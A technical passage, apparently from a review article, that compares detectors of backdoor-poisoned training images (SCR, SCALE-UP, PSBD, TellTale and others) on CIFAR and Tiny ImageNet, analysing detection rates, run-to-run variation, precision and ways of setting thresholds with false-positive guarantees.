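| Dataset | Attacks | Trusted images | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 300 | 99.71% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 3,000 | 99.87% | 0.43% |
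| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 6,000 | 99.81% | 0.23% |

The best rival averages were 86.0% on CIFAR-10, 68.8% on CIFAR-100 and 87.0% on Tiny ImageNet, each from a different detector. Every rival did well on some attacks and failed on others. These are some of the TPRs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Beatrix | FLARE | AGPD | Confusion Training | SPECTRE | SCR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 62.4% | 7.0% | 70.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 98.2% |
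| BPP | 98.4% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 40.8% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.6% |
| COMBAT | 94.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 37.5% | 100.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 81.2% | 41.3% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 99.7% |

BPP's trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colour levels, and COMBAT is a clean-label attack whose trigger comes from a trained generator. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between a network's activations, FLARE combines activations from several layers, and AGPD uses the directions of gradients. SPECTRE had an advantage because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

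Confusion Training's zeros probably come from class screening. It flags samples only in classes that its test picks out, so if the test picks the wrong class, it finds no poison. A shortage of trusted images is a less likely reason, because Qi and colleagues found 92.7% of the poisoned samples in an Adaptive-Blend attack with 250 trusted images, fewer than the 300 that Yang and colleagues used. SCAn, which also screens classes, identified the right class in only five of the twelve attacks, but in those five it found at least 90% of the poison with an FPR of 0.00%. SCR therefore works on more attacks, but SCAn flags fewer clean images in the attacks where it works.

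Yang and colleagues say that they averaged ten independent runs and left out the variation because it was small. With 500 poisoned images per run, a ten-run average can be any multiple of 0.02 percentage points. Yet almost all the printed TPRs are multiples of 0.2 points, which is one image in a single run. For example, 98.2% is exactly 491 of 500. Ten runs that differed even slightly would rarely produce this pattern. The runs may have shared one trained model, or the table may show single runs.

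The comparison also leaves out ASSET, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, and Narcissus is not among the twelve attacks. SCR handled more attacks than the eight rival methods in this set-up, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a trigger that imitates the target class. Such a trigger could be a problem because a mixture of trusted bird images might reproduce part of it.

### Getting references that are really clean

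Thirty trusted images per class is modest for ten classes, but for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes it equals 6% of the training set's size. SCR's detection rate drops with fewer than about ten images per class, because the trusted images no longer cover the variety within a class.

The distribution across classes can matter more than the total. *SAGE* presents a detector mainly for targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image and uses no trigger. It compares each suspect *x* with a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned:

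*g*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *g<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*, with *w<sub>j</sub>* = exp(τ · sim(*x*, *x<sub>j</sub>*)).

The label *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, sim measures how similar two images' features are, and τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate the result. The detector removes *x* if *g*(*x*) is at least 0.5. If the verified set contains no frogs, a verified poison can dominate the result for a clean frog because no other verified image is more similar to it.

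In tests on three targeted attacks, a verified set with the same number of clean images from every class led to the removal of about 180–220 clean images. A random selection led to the removal of about 1,500–2,200, even when it found less of the poison. The paper's table for the balanced default setting implies a higher baseline, roughly 350–505 clean images for the same attacks, so the cost of an unbalanced set may be closer to fourfold than ninefold. Either way, a defender should not just take the first few hundred trustworthy images that come to hand. (On four clean-label backdoor attacks, the same detector left attack success rates of 13–46%, so it is less reliable for backdoors.)

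Drawing references at random from the suspect data is risky. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 300 random images contain at least one poisoned image with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

If a clean-label attack poisons a tenth of the target class, 30 random images from that class will include three poisoned ones on average. Human inspection may not remove them. *SAGE* cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. In the same study, five defences that rely on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image in a hundred. SCR is probably vulnerable too, because a poisoned reference would let the mixture reproduce the trigger and shrink the residual.

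Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label their own photographs or use a trustworthy source. This ensures that the attacker has not touched the images, but they may not resemble the suspect data. Pan and colleagues took their references from the CIFAR-10 test set, which comes from the same collection as the training set. Reference photographs taken with a different camera in different lighting would make ordinary clean images look unusual and probably raise the FPR. The safest arrangement is to collect a balanced sample before outsiders contribute to the dataset, using the same process as for the rest, but this isn't possible for someone who has bought a finished dataset.

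### TellTale: detection without references

Trusted data may not be necessary at all. Gao and colleagues presented TellTale at the NDSS security conference in 2025 as a detector for companies that gather data from many contributors and have no clean set of their own. It falls outside contrastive scoring, because it follows how well an ordinary model fits each sample over the course of training:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record each sample's loss after every pass.
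2. Discard the records from before the model's validation loss levelled off.
3. Compress each remaining curve into a short list of numbers with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the list as a sum of waves, and keep the strength and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and remove the samples that separate from the main group.

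Gao and colleagues compared it with the two earlier detectors on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Attack | ASSET | Confusion Training | TellTale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narcissus | 90.72% / 1.46% | 12.00% / 8.31% | 95.52% / 0.61% |
| Source-specific backdoor | 73.38% / 37.52% | 96.80% / 2.35% | 97.55% / 0.45% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 65.34% / 24.61% | 93.45% / 4.90% | 95.33% / 1.97% |

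A source-specific backdoor works only on images from one class, such as airplanes. TellTale did best on all three attacks, although the other two detectors had trusted data.

The abstract gives 0.61% as the highest FPR in any evaluation, but the paper reports higher, though still low, rates of 1.97% under Adaptive-Blend, 0.75% in a test on ImageNet, and 1.24% (about 620 images) on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, TellTale found 99.9% of the poison at an FPR of 0.17%, while SCR found 98.2% at 1.02% in tests by Yang and colleagues. SCR did better on unpoisoned data, where it lost no samples. These figures give only a rough ranking, because the two groups trained their models separately and Yang and colleagues did not include TellTale in their comparison.

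As with PSBD, the clean images that TellTale flags seem to be mainly difficult ones. Under WaNet and ISSBA, the trained model misclassified about 59% of them. Some may have wrong labels, in which case removing them does no harm.

It is less clear why the method works. Without the Fourier transform, the FPR rose to 40.1%, and without the compression step it rose to 35.3%. Gao and colleagues explain the gain by comparing a loss curve to a signal over time, but the transform acts on the compressed numbers, which no longer correspond to successive passes. A Fourier transform alone preserves the relative distances between samples, so the improvement must come from splitting the result into strength and phase, or from the change of scale. Scale matters because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius of 5 to decide which samples are neighbours. If scale is the reason, the radius may need adjusting for each new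 dataset, although they report good results on images, audio and text with their standard settings.

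## Repeating the run: how much the results change and why

Training the same network on the same images a second time produces a slightly different model, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. SCALE-UP may flag different samples with the second model. It gives the same scores every time it is run on the same model, so measuring this variation requires training the network again.

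### Two re-tests of SCALE-UP

Pal and colleagues ran plain SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 training data to compare it with their own detector, MSPC. Li and colleagues did the same to compare it with theirs, PSBD. Both groups used a ResNet-18 and poisoned 10% of the data. The brackets give standard deviations over three runs, which only Pal and colleagues reported.

| Attack | Pal and colleagues: TPR | FPR | Li and colleagues: TPR | FPR |
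|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 0.569 (0.296) | 0.189 (0.002) | 1.000 | 0.205 |
| Blended | 0.127 (0.007) | 0.183 (0.004) | 0.939 | 0.244 |
| WaNet | 0.439 (0.052) | 0.185 (0.001) | 0.869 | 0.251 |
| Trojan | 0.558 (0.026) | 0.181 (0.003) | 0.921 | 0.227 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.937 (0.004) | 0.178 (0.001) | 0.889 | 0.237 |

Under the Blended attack, SCALE-UP found about 635 of 5,000 poisoned images in one laboratory and about 4,700 in the other. The results for clean images were closer, with SCALE-UP wrongly flagging roughly a fifth to a quarter of them in both laboratories.

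The two re-tests are not fully independent, because Ren Wang and Sijia Liu co-wrote both papers. Neither group gets consistently better results. On Tiny ImageNet, Pal and colleagues found 98.3% of the WaNet-poisoned samples at an FPR of 3.8%, while Li and colleagues found 44.6% at an FPR of 25.4%.

### Differences between the laboratories

The appendices show that the two groups used the same names for different experiments.

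| | Pal and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on SPC | 0.5 | not stated |
| Multipliers | 2 to 12 | not stated |
| Passes through the data | 182 | 100 |
| Data augmentation | none | only for Adaptive-Blend |
| BadNets trigger | 5×5 colour patch | 3×3 checkerboard |
| Blended trigger | random pattern | Hello Kitty picture |
| WaNet cover samples | none mentioned | two per poisoned image |
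| Runs | 3 | 10 |

The missing threshold is the first thing to suspect, but it cannot explain the Blended result. Every flagged poisoned image outscores every unflagged clean one, so any detector satisfies

AUROC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR).

The figures from Li and colleagues therefore imply an AUROC of at least 0.939 × 0.756 ≈ 0.71. Pal and colleagues measured 0.503, so no threshold on their scores could have produced Li and colleagues' result. For BadNets and WaNet, the same calculation does not rule out a difference in threshold as the explanation.

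For BadNets, the patch is a more likely cause. Multiplying the pixel values leaves a black-and-white checkerboard unchanged but can erase the pattern of a coloured patch. Pal and colleagues' tests provide some support for this. SCALE-UP found 93.7% of the images with their Label-Consistent trigger, which uses only the pixel values 0 and 255, but only 58.8% of their TUAP images, which carried a patch like the BadNets one. Neither attack changes the labels, but they also perturb the images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patch.

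The Hello Kitty picture may likewise survive brightening better than a random pattern does, but neither group tested this by swapping one for the other. The picture can't be the whole explanation, because both groups used it for Adaptive-Blend, and SCALE-UP still found 4.2% of the poisoned samples in one laboratory and 72.1% in the other. However, the two Adaptive-Blend attacks also differed in that Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data instead of 0.3% and used augmentation.

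The WaNet gap is harder to explain, because the group that used cover samples found twice as much of the poison on CIFAR-10, even though cover samples should make it harder to find.

Normalisation is another possible difference. Many training programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before passing an image to the network. Multiplying the pixels after this step is a different test. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel of 0.4 becomes −0.4, and tripling that gives −1.2, which corresponds to a pixel of 0.2. The pixel gets darker, whereas tripling its original value would have turned it white. Li and colleagues left out normalisation in the experiments that introduced PSBD. Pal and colleagues do not mention it, but they clip values to between 0 and 1, which suggests that they multiplied the original pixels.

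### Differences between runs in one laboratory

The BadNets TPR of 0.569 has a standard deviation of 0.296 over three runs, so the best and worst runs must differ by at least 0.51. Retraining therefore changed the number of poisoned images detected by more than 2,500. The three values might have been 0.26, 0.60 and 0.85, for example, or 0.40, 0.40 and 0.91.

Even with this much variation between runs in one laboratory, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement over BadNets. If *s* is the standard deviation of three values, the highest can exceed the mean by at most 2*s*/√3, so the best of Pal and colleagues' three runs reached at most about 0.91 (or 0.99, if they divided by three instead of two when computing *s*). In the other laboratory, the average over ten runs was 1.000, so none of the ten fell below 0.995. All three runs in one laboratory therefore did worse than all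 ten in the other. If the thirteen runs were interchangeable, this would happen one time in 286, because there are 286 ways to choose three runs from thirteen.

The FPR in the same three runs hardly moved. If each clean image had an independent 18.9% chance of being flagged, the FPR over 45,000 images would have a standard deviation of

√(0.189 × 0.811 / 45,000) ≈ 0.0018,

which is close to the reported 0.002. The same formula for 5,000 independent poisoned images gives 0.007, and the reported figure is more than forty times that. Clean images differ from one another, so small changes in the model largely average out. Poisoned images share a trigger. If the model stops recognising the patch at a certain brightness, thousands of them can change sides together.

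The coarse score makes this worse. With multipliers from 2 to 12 and a threshold of 0.5, an image needs six matching copies out of eleven to be flagged. Suppose one model predicts "bird" for the poisoned images up to ×7 and another only up to ×6. All of them are flagged with the first model, where they score 6/11 ≈ 0.55, and none with the second, where they score 5/11 ≈ 0.45. The original multipliers, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, give the same result, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

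The AUROC for BadNets varied much less than the TPR, with a standard deviation of 0.057. This fits the explanation, since a small shift in scores can move many images across the threshold without changing the ranking much. MSPC's TPR on BadNets was 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, so the mask appears to have removed both the missed images and the variation between runs.

MSPC's results are also unstable. Its TPR on WaNet was 0.879 with a standard deviation of 0.170, which fits two runs near 0.98 and one near 0.68. A single bad run would explain why MSPC seemed to do better on WaNet at the lower poisoning rate of 5%, where its average TPR was 0.999.

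Variation also depends on the trigger. SCALE-UP failed every time against the Blended attack and succeeded every time against Label-Consistent, with TPR standard deviations of only 0.007 and 0.004. TPR varied most under attacks between these extremes, where brightening damages the trigger but doesn't always destroy it.

### How strongly the model learned the backdoor

The backdoor itself sometimes varies from run to run. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, using five random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) for each of four attacks. For BadNets, Blended and BPP, the attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point. For WaNet it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, so a single run could have produced either figure.

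The weaker backdoors produced weaker signals inside the network. One measure combines how strongly a group of units responds to the trigger with how much those units influence the output. It was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with weak backdoors, compared with 8.9–9.6 in the others. Tajalli and colleagues did not run SCALE-UP across the seeds, so the experiment shows that the signal available to a detector varies, but not how this affects TPR or FPR.

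In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied the attack and the poisoning rate and compared backdoor strength, measured by how much the trigger changed the most affected units, with the AUROC of several detectors. Stronger backdoors were generally easier to detect. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in strength accounted for about half of the variation in AUROC. In one demonstration with two detectors that examine internal features, weakening the attacks lowered average AUROCs from about 0.98 to around 0.7.

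That correlation comes from comparing different attacks and poisoning rates, which may not behave like repeated runs of one attack. Strength, at least as measured by attack success, also does not explain the swings in the BadNets results. Pal and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00 for BadNets, so by the usual measure all the models had learned the backdoor. But that measure uses the unaltered trigger, and two models that both respond to it every time can still differ in how they respond to a patch damaged by brightening.

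A defender cannot raise the poisoning rate, but can choose a training method that strengthens any backdoor present. Zhang and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation:

minimise over θ: max<sub>‖ε‖≤ρ</sub> *L*(θ + ε).

Here θ is the model's weights, *L* is the training loss, and ε is a change to the weights of size at most ρ. Each step searches for the ε that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss under that change. This made the most trigger-sensitive units respond more strongly and raised the TPR of existing detectors by an average of 34 percentage points. Those detectors also examine internal features, and it is an open question whether the same training would make SCALE-UP's results vary less between runs.

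### Checkpoints and reference samples

The result can also change with the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Li and colleagues tracked how much dropout made predictions vary over 100 passes through the data. For BadNets, the gap in this variation between poisoned and clean images settled only in the later stages. These measurements concern dropout, but the effect of brightening also depends on how closely the model fits its training images, which changes during training.

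Detectors that take their threshold from trusted images have a further source of variation. If the threshold is meant to flag a share *q* of clean images and the defender estimates it from *m* trusted ones, the share it really flags has a standard deviation of about

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*).

PSBD flags images using a quantile of the trusted images' scores, with *q* = 0.25 and, on CIFAR-10, *m* = 2,500 trusted images. If the trusted images resemble the clean training images, the share of clean images flagged has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points from the choice of trusted images alone, or about 390 of 45,000 clean images. With 100 trusted images it would be 4.3 points, or about 1,950 images. Any variation from retraining would be additional. Pal and colleagues used a fixed threshold in their SCALE-UP runs, so the choice of trusted images did not contribute to the variation they found.

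### False alarms that depend on the seed

Results on unpoisoned data can also vary by chance from run to run. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 with five seeds. The detector flagged an average of 1.3% of the images, but it flagged none in three runs and 3.46% (1,731 images) and 3.00% (1,499 images) in the other two.

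This detector combines spectral signatures, a method for finding outlying internal representations, with activation clustering. It does not use contrastive scoring. The false alarms came from the clustering, which splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35% of the class.

Tamang doesn't determine the cause, but a single class may have split unevenly in each bad run. If the smaller group fell below the 35% limit, the detector would have flagged all of it. The counts fit this explanation, since 1,731 and 1,499 images are 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class. If it is right, 20 more images in the smaller group would have reduced the first false alarm from 1,731 images to none. SCALE-UP doesn't cluster images, but it applies a threshold to a coarse score, so a small change in the model can also greatly change the number of images it flags.

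### Evidence that the variation is small

Li and colleagues ran ten trials of every experiment and left out the variances because they found them "relatively small". Yang and colleagues, who introduced SCR, say something similar about their ten runs. If both are right, some detectors are much steadier than SCALE-UP was on BadNets. Without the variances, a reader cannot tell how small they were, or whether every trial included training a new model.

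Two tables by Li and colleagues give different SCALE-UP results for the Adaptive-Blend attack, although they state that the second table repeats the results of the first. The results for PSBD and most of the other detectors do match. SCALE-UP's TPR on CIFAR-10 is 72.1% in the first table and 77.9% in the second, and on Tiny ImageNet it is 65.1% and 50.5%. This may be a copying error. If the entries are instead separate ten-run averages, single runs on Tiny ImageNet must vary widely. Their standard deviation would have to be about 17 percentage points for a gap of 14.6 points to occur even one time in twenty.

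In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran their own repeat test, with ten runs of each defence on CIFAR-100 and BadNets poisoning 0.5% of the data. Accuracy on clean images stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate remaining after defence fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Checking only clean accuracy would have missed most of this instability.

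### A protocol for repeated runs

Three runs are too few to find occasional failures. If a detector fails on a share *p* of seeds, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column below gives the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level when every run has succeeded.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure that affects 20% of seeds | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
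|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |

Ten runs are a reasonable standard for a published test, and five are a minimum for a defender with limited computing time. A workable procedure is:

1. Before the first run, fix the network, training schedule, checkpoint, multipliers and threshold. Write down the exact trigger and whether the code multiplies pixels before or after normalisation.
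2. Train a new model for each seed. In a benchmark, also choose a new set of images to poison. If the method uses trusted images, draw a new sample of them.
3. Record the clean accuracy, attack success rate, TPR, FPR and AUROC of every run. Print all the values or at least the worst one, together with the mean and standard deviation.
4. Repeat the test on unpoisoned data. Abad and colleagues recommend this too, and most of the papers they reviewed do not discuss it.
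5. Save every sample's score and measure how far the sets of flagged images overlap.

On a real dataset TPR and FPR are unavailable, but the defender can still measure the number of flagged images and the overlap between runs. The overlap matters because a steady FPR doesn't mean that the same images are flagged each time. Suppose every run flags 19% of the clean images. If these are always the same images, removing everything that any of ten runs flagged still costs 19%. If each run flags an independent selection, it costs

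1 − 0.81<sup>10</sup> ≈ 88%.

Requiring a majority of runs to agree would avoid most of that loss in the second case but none of it in the first. The defender should choose the rule before looking at the results, because picking the run with the most convenient number of flags makes repeating it pointless.

When repeated runs agree, the result depends little on the seed for that dataset, network and attack, but it can still be wrong. When Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the clustering detector flagged none of the 50,000 images on any of the five seeds, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. At that rate, half of the target class was poisoned, so the smaller group probably exceeded the 35% limit every time.

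## Setting a threshold and counting the clean samples lost

Even with steady scores, the defender has to decide how many samples to delete. Weighing the clean samples lost against the poison removed requires knowing both the detector's two error rates and how rare the poison is.

### From detection rates to precision

Let *N* be the number of samples and ρ the poisoning rate. The detector flags TPR·ρ*N* poisoned samples and FPR·(1 − ρ)*N* clean ones, and *N* cancels in the formula for precision:

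precision = TPR·ρ / ( TPR·ρ + FPR·(1 − ρ) ).

Li and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.899 and an FPR of 0.244 for SCALE-UP, averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. This example applies those rates to a set of 50,000 images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4,495 of 5,000 | 10,980 of 45,000 | 29% |
| 1% | 450 of 500 | 12,078 of 49,500 | 3.6% |
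| 0.1% | 45 of 50 | 12,188 of 49,950 | 0.4% |
| None | 0 | 12,200 of 50,000 | 0% |

The odds that a flagged image is poisoned are the starting odds times TPR/FPR, which is about 3.7 here. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they rise to 3.7 to 99, so the flagged image still has about a 96% chance of being clean.

The table assumes that both rates stay the same as the poisoning rate changes. Li and colleagues partly tested this by halving the poisoning rate to 5% for six of the seven attacks. SCALE-UP's average TPR was then 0.918 and its average FPR 0.225, both close to their earlier values. At 1% they tested only Adaptive-Blend, and SCALE-UP found about three quarters of the poisoned samples. A rarer trigger may leave a weaker backdoor, so the TPR in the lower rows could be too high. The last row also assumes that a model without a backdoor responds to brightened clean images much as a backdoored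 one does.

### How low the false positive rate must be

For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

FPR = TPR·ρ/(1 − ρ).

With the same TPR of 0.899:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in 50,000 | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.009% |

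At 1% poisoning, SCALE-UP's false positive rate is about 27 times too high. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.01%, matters mainly for very large datasets, such as those collected from the web, where it can still mean many poisoned samples.

The tests by Yang and colleagues show how other detectors measure up. These are their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, converted to counts:

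| Detector | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PSBD | 500 | 5,598 | 8% |
| Confusion Training | 476 | 1,980 | 19% |
| SCR | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| AGPD | 354 | fewer than 3 | over 99% |

SCR just about reaches one half. AGPD keeps almost every clean image but leaves 146 poisoned ones in the data, about twice as many as Turner and colleagues needed for an effective backdoor. High precision alone is therefore a poor goal for a cleaning step.

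### Ways to set the threshold

A fixed value is the simplest choice, but the same number can mean very different things on different datasets. RPP, the detector that Lin and colleagues propose, shows how different. It adds random noise to an image several times (three by default) and averages the largest change in any class probability:

RPP(*x*) = (1/*J*) Σ<sub>*j*=1</sub><sup>*J*</sup> max<sub>*c*</sub> | *P<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) − *P<sub>c</sub>*(*x* + ε<sub>*j*</sub>) |.

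Here *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of class *c*, ε<sub>*j*</sub> is the noise in copy *j*, and *J* is the number of copies. A small change is suspicious. Lin and colleagues set the threshold from trusted images and got around 0.5 on balanced data, but about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others. A defender who used 0.5 on the uneven dataset would probably flag most of it.

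MSPC also has a fixed threshold, zero, which is built into the method and not chosen by the defender. Lin and colleagues ran MSPC with its recommended settings on CIFAR-10 under BadNets. It flagged 22.7% of clean images when the classes were balanced, 45.1% when the target class was twice as large as each other class, and 16.5% when it was ten times as large. The defender can't tell in advance which of these losses to expect.

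Another approach is to remove a fixed number of samples, based on a known or assumed poisoning rate. Spectral Signatures removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples. This works badly if the defender doesn't know the target class. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the reported rates imply that Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE each removed about 7,500 images, so both apparently removed 1.5 × 500 = 750 from each of the ten classes. With 10% poisoned, 1.5 times the expected number would have exceeded the size of a class, and both methods removed half of the dataset. SPECTRE caught 95% of the poisoned images this way but also discarded 45% of the clean ones.

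When Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples, which a real defender wouldn't know, it flagged 474 poisoned BadNets images and only about 25 clean ones. A defender who guesses too low a number limits the TPR. If the defender removes 500 samples and 5,000 are poisoned, at least 90% of the poisoned samples remain. If the defender removes 500 samples and there is no attack, all 500 are clean, but the number of clean samples lost can never exceed the number the defender chose to remove.

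A class-level screen, as in SCR and SCAn, suits routine cleaning because it removes no samples when every class passes. But one wrong decision about a class can expose many of its clean samples to removal or leave all of its poisoned samples in the dataset.

### Why PSBD loses clean images by design

PSBD flags every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the trusted clean images. If clean training images score like the trusted ones, PSBD flags a quarter of them, or 12,500 images in an unpoisoned set of 50,000. Li and colleagues accept this loss and describe the threshold as roughly the "tolerable loss rate" for clean data. The loss is no smaller when there is no attack, because PSBD doesn't check whether the low-scoring images form a separate group.

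In the PSBD paper's CIFAR-10 tests, an average of 13.6% of clean samples were lost. At that rate, an unpoisoned training set would lose 6,800 images. The paper also describes a model trained on unpoisoned data to study the effect of dropout, but it doesn't report how many images PSBD would have flagged with that model.

In the re-test by Yang and colleagues, the percentile only loosely controlled how many clean samples were lost. Assuming they kept the 25th percentile, that one setting gave PSBD FPRs ranging from 1.0% under two attacks on CIFAR-100 to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 under BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses visual attributes as triggers. In the BAAT test, PSBD flagged about 13,000 clean images and one of the 500 poisoned ones.

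The low figures on CIFAR-100 probably come from overfitting. A model trained on the clean dataset classified only about 75% of test images correctly, but it had presumably fitted nearly all its training images. It would be less confident about trusted images from outside the training set, so dropout could reduce its confidence in them by less. This lowers the trusted scores and therefore the threshold, so fewer clean training images fall below it. Poisoned images can also stay above the lower threshold, and the average TPR on CIFAR-100 was only 55%.

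A stricter percentile would sometimes be better. For BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.993 and an FPR of 8.8%. This AUROC means that a random clean image looks more suspicious than a random poisoned one about 0.7% of the time. Even if the flagged clean images account for all of those cases, they look more suspicious than a random poisoned image at most 0.007/0.088 ≈ 8% of the time on average. A stricter percentile could therefore spare most of them while missing few additional poisoned images. This would be much harder for ISSBA, which has an AUROC of 0.907, and the defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

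### What a guaranteed false positive rate covers

Conformal prediction offers a more principled way to use trusted images. It requires the scores of the trusted images and of a new clean image to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image is then as likely to be the most suspicious of the group as any other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, state the standard rule. With *n* trusted images, compute

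*p* = (1 + number of trusted images at least as suspicious as the new one) / (*n* + 1),

and flag the new image if *p* ≤ α. The chance of flagging a clean image is then at most α. With 99 trusted images and α = 5%, for example, the detector flags an image only if at most four trusted images look equally or more suspicious.

Because *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), a strict FPR limit requires many trusted images. At 1% poisoning, the limit is 0.9%, which requires at least 110 images. At 0.01% poisoning, it is 0.009%, which requires about 11,100. With fewer images, the rule would never flag anything.

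This limit is an average over all the trusted sets the defender might have drawn. A particular set can be unlucky and give a higher FPR. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), therefore prove a stronger statement: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of trusted images, the FPR is at most α. Their threshold λ satisfies

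*F̂*(λ) = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) ),

where *F̂*(λ) is the share of trusted images that score λ or less, and high scores are suspicious. The square root is a safety margin. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of *n* scores can stray from the true one.

With 1,000 trusted images and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee an FPR of 5%, the defender must set the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile of the trusted scores instead of the 95th. The theorem can't guarantee an FPR below 4.3% with this many images. Reducing the margin to 0.9 points would take about 22,000 trusted images.

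When the requested limit is smaller than the margin, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest trusted score. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but a short calculation does. The FPR can exceed α only if none of the *n* trusted images belongs to the most suspicious share α of clean images. The probability of that is

(1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1,000 trusted images, this equals 5% at α ≈ 0.3%. A defender who flags only images that outscore all 1,000 can therefore be 95% sure of losing at most 0.3% of the clean ones, or 150 in 50,000. For a limit of 0.9%, about 330 trusted images are enough. (The calculation assumes that scores are independent and don't tie, so it would not suit SCALE-UP's six possible values without changes.)

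A limit on the false positive rate doesn't guarantee that the detector finds any poison. A detector that flags 5% of images at random would meet a 5% limit. Xian and colleagues point out that a guarantee on the TPR would need assumptions about the poisoned data, which the defender doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues reverse the conformal rule. Their detector, CASCADE, tests whether an image–caption pair fits in with a reference set of pairs presumed poisoned. The guarantee therefore limits how many poisoned pairs pass as clean, but not how many clean pairs are lost. Even that limit may not hold, because CASCADE fills the reference set with the pairs that looked most suspicious in an earlier step, and the remaining poisoned pairs may differ from them. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned and a threshold that catches them all, CASCADE's FPR averaged 5.79%, which gives a precision of 8%.

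### Why training samples may break the guarantee

Xian and colleagues designed their method to screen inputs to a finished model, which they explicitly distinguish from cleaning training data. In their tests, the measured false positive rate closely followed the chosen limit for ten attacks on each of two datasets. The models there had not been trained on the trusted images or the new inputs. When the method is applied to a training set, the model has fitted the clean samples but usually not the trusted ones, so the two groups' scores may no longer be exchangeable.

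RPP shows the difference. Lin and colleagues set its threshold with 100 trusted images and α = 5%, and state that the FPR is at most

α + 1/(*n* + 1) ≈ 6.0%.

The reported false positive rate stayed between 4.0% and 5.5% when the trusted set and the test set were split from the same pool of held-out clean images. In the balanced CIFAR-10 sets inspected for poison, it ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% and exceeded 6.0% under seven of ten attacks.

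Chance could explain some of this. Lin and colleagues say the limit holds for any given trusted set, but their proof only shows that it holds on average. With 100 trusted images, about one set in twenty should give an FPR above 10%. (They describe the held-out figures as 95th percentiles, which can't be right, because the 95th percentile should be near 10%.) But bad luck with the trusted set can hardly explain the FPRs of 16.2% and 19.6% for two of the attacks. Overfitting probably contributed, because a model tends to be steadier on images it has trained on and RPP uses steadiness as a sign of poisoning, but overfitting doesn't explain why the FPR differed sixfold between attacks.

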